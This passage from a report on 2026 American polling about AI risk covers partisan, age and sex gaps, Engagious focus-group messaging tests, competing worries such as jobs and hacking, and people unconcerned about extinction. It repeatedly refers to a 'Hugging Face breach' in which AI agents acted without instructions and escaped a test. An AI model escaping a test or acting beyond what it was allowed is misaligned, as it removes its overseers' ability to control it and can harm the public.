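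In Quinnipiac's March survey, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI. In its September survey, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The lower figure doesn't mean that Americans had become less worried, because the March question covered every worry about AI.

### Party, age and sex

Earlier surveys found little connection between politics and worry about AI, but several polls from 2026 show Democrats more worried than Republicans. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

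The incidents can't have created the gap between Democrats and Republicans, because in March Quinnipiac had already found 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans "very concerned" about AI. They may have widened it. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", and Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, so voters now have leaders with opposing views to follow. But Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, also wants federal action.

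The gap between left and right depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 17% on each side said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 26% on the left and 17% on the right saw a "significant" risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, found that views on AI did not closely follow party or age.

Young adults were more negative about AI in some ways. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In Quinnipiac's March survey, Generation Z was no more likely than baby boomers to be "very concerned" about AI, but was much more likely to expect fewer jobs (81% to 66%). Some of young people's hostility may therefore be about work.

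The same survey found that 44% of women and 32% of men were "very concerned". There seems to be no comparable evidence on religion from after the summer. The Clearer Thinking survey, in which spiritual people worried slightly more, took place long before the breach.

### What changed minds in the focus groups

The research firm Engagious ran dial tests of messages about AI risk with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions. Engagious held one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August.

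Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends opening a message about AI with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. The recommended message then turns to the Hugging Face breach, followed by the possibility that people will use AI to cause a catastrophe or that AI will threaten humanity by itself. It ends with specific regulations, such as requiring companies to be able to switch off their AI in a crisis.

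In the first round, Engagious had argued that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced this argument with a simple account of the breach, which it reports had a "sizable persuasive effect". Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible.

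That is close to what Slovic's theory predicts. It also makes sense that an event would persuade people more than the word of company leaders, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they had little or no trust in those leaders.

Most participants hadn't heard of the breach before, and many were horrified. The story had been out for about a month, which suggests that much of the public had missed it too. Polls from late July and August may show little change because few people knew what had happened.

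Engagious changed more than one part of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the risks sound like Hollywood. Participants then mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the script had already brought films to mind. No group seems to have heard the new script without the breach, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the breach.

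The evidence for the recommended order is also limited. Engagious expected before the research that starting with present problems would work, and it doesn't describe any group that heard the same messages in a different order. Its summary doesn't name who commissioned the work or give the number of participants. The research aimed to find a persuasive case for regulation. People in a focus group may also become more alarmed when they see that others are horrified.

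Participants in the first round backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so people may not need to be alarmed about extinction to support rules on AI. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

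### Worries that compete with extinction

AI agents acted without instructions in the breach, but most Americans still worried more about what people would do with AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% of many lost jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Some people may have concluded from the Hugging Face breach only that AI is good at hacking.

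Other threats to humanity also compete for attention. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction, between 9% and 16% included robots or AI, compared with between 53% and 65% who included nuclear war.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that his main concern was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He also mentioned *Terminator*, but said he had no way to control where AI was going. A pollster might record him as worried about AI, but little in his answer suggests that he expects to do anything about it.

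It is too early to know whether any alarm from the summer will fade. Pew's figures suggest that concern can last, since it stayed near its 2023 level for three years, but they can't show whether the same people remained worried or new stories kept replacing old ones.

### People who stayed calm

In Quinnipiac's September survey, 25% of Americans were not so concerned or not concerned at all that AI could threaten human survival. Politico's polling in six Western countries had similar results, according to IRTAFAX's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Depending on the country, 22% to 33% of respondents thought the risk of AI destroying humanity was very low or nonexistent.

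The polls offer less evidence of why people reacted as they did. CBS News found that people who didn't expect AI to take jobs were less pessimistic about it in other ways. Personal experience may also matter, since half of respondents in the ABC poll said AI was good for them personally, though 57% thought it was bad for society.

Other people accept some danger but think stopping would be worse. CBS News found that few Americans wanted to halt AI completely, because most thought the country had to develop it faster than China and many hoped for medical discoveries. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that American rules would not restrain China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

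The conservatives who had dismissed the first round's warnings also had a reason, since they had heard predictions from people who run AI companies but no example of the danger. Asking for an example was sensible, and the breach gave them one of AI agents escaping a test, though not of AI threatening humanity.
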